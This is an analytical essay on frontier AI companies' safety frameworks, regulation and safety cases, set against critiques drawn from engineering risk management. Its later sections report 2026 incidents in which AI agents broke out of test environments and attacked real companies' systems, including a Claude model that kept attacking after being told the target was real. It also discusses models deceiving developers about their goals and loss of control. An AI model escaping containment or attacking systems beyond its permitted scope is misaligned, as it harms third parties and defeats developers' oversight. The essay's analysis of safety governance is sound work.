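In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI set High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. Like Anthropic in 2023, OpenAI gives the size of the harm but doesn't specify what probability of it would be tolerable.

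OpenAI's numbers for self-improvement also differ from Anthropic's. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up. The comparison is rough, because the companies use different baselines and OpenAI's High threshold applies earlier. Still, they chose quite different speeds for much the same danger, as one would expect if each set its own threshold.

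At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision, which a board committee can overrule. OpenAI says explicitly that this decision includes accepting any remaining risk, whereas in British nuclear power an official at the regulator would do that.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The clause would also make its standard depend partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor, whereas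 HSE's upper limit on tolerable risk does not change when one operator runs a less safe plant.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced it had introduced safety cases, which it describes as evidence-based safety arguments, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. That description covers only part of the engineering definition of a safety case, which also requires a stated use and environment and a level of risk that somebody has already judged acceptable. Staff use could perhaps meet those conditions, since OpenAI controls who has access and what the model can reach. The conditions would be much harder to meet for a general public release, for the reasons Khlaaf gives about general-purpose systems.

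Google DeepMind has corrected part of what Khlaaf and Myers West objected to. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. It extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Somebody now has to approve the safety case, as in engineering, but that approval comes from a governance body within the company.

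Outsiders have also examined these companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside their own operations. The assessment had a one-month window.

### What the law leaves to the company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also describe how they set and assess their thresholds and how they use outside evaluators, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which risks a company must address, but not what probability is acceptable, so a company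 is unlikely to break the law by choosing a lenient threshold. The law also doesn't require an independent audit.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, goes further. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk, justify them, and explain how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. But the companies define the tiers themselves, mostly in terms of capabilities, and can release a model without the AI Office's approval.

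In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had defined a quantitative risk tolerance. Because the criteria come from the same tradition as Khlaaf's, the low scores confirm that the frameworks depart from that tradition, but they don't show that following it would make AI safer. The study predates Anthropic's Risk Reports.

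The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

### The three claims in late 2026

Companies still choose their own thresholds. Legislators have required them to publish and explain their choices but have not set the thresholds for them. The thresholds are still based on what a model can do, and on this point Anthropic has moved away from Khlaaf's standard by dropping its numerical definition of catastrophe and its promise to keep its risk at an acceptable level.

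The claim that no independent body verifies the companies' statements is now too broad. METR has independently checked one important claim at one company, Anthropic. It saw internal data, reached its own conclusions and found a public statement that gave readers the wrong impression. This check was much weaker than those a nuclear operator faces, because Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and decided how much of the evidence to publish. Anthropic's chief executive seems to agree that voluntary checks are not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies.

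The claim that nobody with public authority has accepted the risk also stands. The AI Office comes closest, since it receives the companies' reasoning, but it doesn't grant licences based on that reasoning. Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and responsible scaling officer make that decision, and at OpenAI the chief executive has the final say unless the board steps in.

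## How have researchers in or close to the labs answered?

No researcher in or close to the AI companies appears to have published a substantive reply that names Khlaaf. Some have defended the frameworks against similar objections from other people, and others have tried to supply what she finds missing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, has published the fullest defence. He led the development of version 3.0 of the company's policy and gave his own view of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

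### A first step toward regulation

Karnofsky wanted the policies to make companies build protections with some urgency, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to spread knowledge of which AI abilities are dangerous. Getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core aim. He accepts the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies" and doesn't think voluntary policies can keep the risk low.

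The regulation he has in mind would give Khlaaf some of what she asks for. It is inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration and would require developers to make a case that the risks of their models are low. He would want governments to enforce it if the political will appeared. He differs from her mainly over how much a company's own policy is worth in the meantime.

The companies' safety policies have influenced the law, as Karnofsky hoped. Williams and Freund (2026) write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. (Both work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.) But Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. He thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, an undemanding company policy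 could hold regulation back as easily as advance it.

Karnofsky cites Anthropic's filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons as evidence that the policies change companies' behaviour. He believes the filters would be much easier to bypass without the policy, because the work on them needed help from many teams with other priorities. A critic commenting on his post thought that about ten hours of effort would still defeat any model's safeguards, but admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours. Neither gives the measured failure rate that an engineer would ask for.

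Other parts of Karnofsky's account support Khlaaf's critique. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what its ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it required less. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

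Karnofsky's remedy was to let staff report a high risk without halting the company's work. Nuclear operators are also tempted to understate risk, but their remedy is to have someone else judge the safety case. Karnofsky favours outside review but explains why Anthropic was slow to require it. Companies had almost no experience with it, and an unreasonable reviewer could do damage that the company would struggle to answer in public. Impartial reviewers were also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety nonprofits and may donate to them. He adds that the requirement should ideally start at a somewhat lower level of capability.

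Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic chooses its goals. The company used to ask what would make the risk low, and now it asks what is "ambitious but achievable". Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Britain's ALARP rule also weighs cost against risk, but it favours safety and applies only below a fixed upper limit on risk. Karnofsky's approach has no such limit. He says things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

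Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They changed their minds after considering Anthropic's options if it failed to put adequate protections in place. It could pause and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the commitment and invoke an escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. They still say that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", and that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

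Khlaaf was less forgiving. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said that Anthropic had focused on possible catastrophes since its first policy and given too little attention to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She also said it was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Candour helps outsiders judge a company, but it doesn't make the product safer. A nuclear operator who admitted to the regulator that a reactor fell short of the standard would still not get a licence for it.

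### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, all of GovAI, defended capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to define a tolerable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately define the tolerable risk. Most companies have adopted capability thresholds without defining a tolerable risk first.

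Karnofsky gives an example of how hard it is to estimate risk. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this a "grey zone" and expects companies to be in it for a long time.

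If a model can't be proved either safe or dangerous, a regulator who demanded proof of safety would keep it off the market, while one who demanded proof of danger would allow it. Safety engineers put the burden of proof on the developer, and Khlaaf wants to do the same for AI. Karnofsky's reply is more about politics than engineering. He thinks he overestimated policymakers' willingness to assume that AI is dangerous until somebody proves it safe.

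In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared company thresholds with numerical risk limits from other industries. This suggests where a limit might lie, but someone still has to estimate how likely a model is to cause the harm.

Even a rough estimate could be useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the expected deaths per year from a certain kind of misuse are the product of four quantities: how many people try it, what share of them get past the safeguards, what share of those succeed only because of the model, and how many people die each time. Suppose also that analysts know each quantity to within a factor of three either way. If all four errors go in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of

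3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the comparable margin is 3^√4 = 9. An estimate this rough doesn't help when the risk is close to the limit. But if the estimate is 100 times the limit, the risk is too high even in the worst case. The method fails when nobody knows even roughly how large one of the quantities is, such as the chance that a model has harmful goals it is hiding.

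Khlaaf concedes the difficulty and would assess risk for one use at a time, which helps when the missing numbers are available for that use. A hospital knows roughly how many patients a skin-cancer classifier will see, and it can check the classifier's answers against biopsies. Nobody has comparable records of terrorists using chatbots. Capability thresholds are therefore defensible as a stopgap for rare and deliberate misuse, but they are a poor substitute for risk assessment in everyday uses, where companies could measure the harm directly.

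### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Other researchers have tried to adapt the safety case to models that have no single use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen propose four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that it can be trusted even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer could defer to credible AI advisors. The paper came from outside the large AI companies, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to this line of research in their frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, has built templates based on this research, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out certain cyberattacks.

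In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, assess this work. They point out that its proponents justify safety cases by their record in other industries, and that this justification fails if the proponents leave out those industries' techniques. The main thing they find missing is attention to the whole life of a system. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development as well as test results. The proposals for AI mostly focus on whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour just before release. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one of the UK institute's templates for resting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two.

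Khlaaf could agree with most of this. But the York researchers want to repair these safety cases, and their worked example covers two hazardous events, in which a model provides capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or deceives its developers about its goals. Khlaaf and Myers West set "speculative capabilities" aside because nobody can verify them and so, in their view, safety frameworks can't be applied to them. Specialists in Khlaaf's own field evidently think at least some of these concerns can go through a normal risk assessment.

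Habli had earlier led *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which extends the safety case to whole systems built on AI, including general-purpose models, while keeping the requirement to consider context. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge it as an attempt to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it has no concrete risk thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to judge what risk is acceptable.

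The objection about thresholds is a little unfair. The critics themselves say that democratic institutions should set the tolerable level of risk, so academics who design a method can only leave that number open. The objection about advisors is stronger, particularly against Clymer and colleagues' fourth argument. If a company relied on one AI system to judge whether another was safe, the public would have even less say than it does now.

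### Hazards that no list of uses contains

Khlaaf's use-by-use method can miss harms that aren't tied to any intended use, such as large-scale misuse and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they can't readily stop it. Khlaaf and Myers West are sceptical of loss of control, and criticise AI researchers for the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to models.

Public authorities take loss of control more seriously. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which has tested models for AI companies, note that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both address it. That matters for Khlaaf's argument because she wants public institutions to decide which risks are acceptable, and some have now decided that companies must deal with this one, though they have not said how likely it is.

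Several incidents in 2026 also make the word "speculative" hard to defend. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, recounts two of them. In July, OpenAI admitted that AI agents had broken out of a supposedly secure test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face was not involved in the test, and attacking it was not an intended use of the agents. In September, Google announced that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Anthropic described four more cases, also in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

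Ordinary engineering failures played a part. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf's colleague Boyan Milanov held AI companies responsible for failing to implement standard cybersecurity protocols. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh blamed the Hugging Face incident on a chain of poor human decisions and called for treating AI as engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West recommend hazard and operability studies, in which engineers would have asked what happens if the test environment is not isolated.

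The misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models could reach real systems, but not why they continued. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The UK AI Security Institute investigated similar behaviour after a Claude model attacked a real software project in one of the institute's own tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, although newer Claude models attacked less. The model's behaviour was therefore a hazard in itself, which better isolation would have contained but not removed.

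These incidents fall far short of extinction, and Khlaaf can accept that models sometimes act outside their developers' control and still call claims about extinction unsubstantiated. But the incidents do suggest that an operational design domain for a capable model should cover its developer's own test environment.

### Work beyond the training data

Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in 2025 that the neural networks behind current models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". Later results have made this claim look wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The same day, three computer scientists posted a solution to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that AI had generated the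 main ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses both results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

One could defend the premise by arguing that a new theorem falls within the distribution because the training data contain plenty of mathematics. But the data also contain plenty of biology and computer code, so the premise would then offer little reassurance about misuse.

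In *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Gault (2025) covered a filter meant to stop Claude from helping people build nuclear weapons. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf dismissed the filter as security theater, arguing that a model is only as good as its training data and that the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is weaker if models can work out things they were never shown, although reasoning alone can't replace secret experimental results.

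Her doubts about military use are better founded. A model can fail many times to prove a theorem as long as it succeeds once, and software can check the proof. But a model that helps select targets has to be reliable in unfamiliar conditions, often with no quick way to check its answer.

The same goes for her demand for independent evidence about what models can do. Anthropic withheld a model from public release while making claims about its computer security skills. Khlaaf objects in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that the company gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated tools, and that withholding the model kept experts from validating the claims. Another commentator, Ajder, found the claims substantial. The break-ins of 2026 show that models can attack real systems, but they don't provide the missing false-positive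 rates.

Khlaaf's central objections, about who sets the thresholds and who checks the claims, don't depend on the premise. They become more pressing if models can do things nobody trained them to do, because developers will find it harder to list the hazards in advance.

### Critics who share her standards and fear extinction

Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously also fault the frameworks for ignoring established risk management. One is Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, who later helped score twelve companies' frameworks against such standards. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) called the policies a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, but he considered their core principles wrong and wanted companies to start from existing risk management instead. He also thought "catastrophic scaling" might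 be a better name for a policy that could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction.

Campos doubted that a framework could improve substantially within a few years. Anthropic's record since then is mixed, because its revisions added Risk Reports but dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of extinction from AI for many years, also compared the frameworks with mature risk management and found that they fell short. It published this critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, in April 2025.

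There are people with similar fears inside the companies. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years works out at

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1% a year. Since extinction would kill everyone, that is also each person's annual risk of dying from it. Starr's proposed upper bound for nuclear power was 10⁻⁴ a year, about 100 times lower.

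Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate for AI as a whole, and no engineer could use it in a safety case. But anyone who believes it has even more reason than Khlaaf to want someone outside the companies to set the limit.
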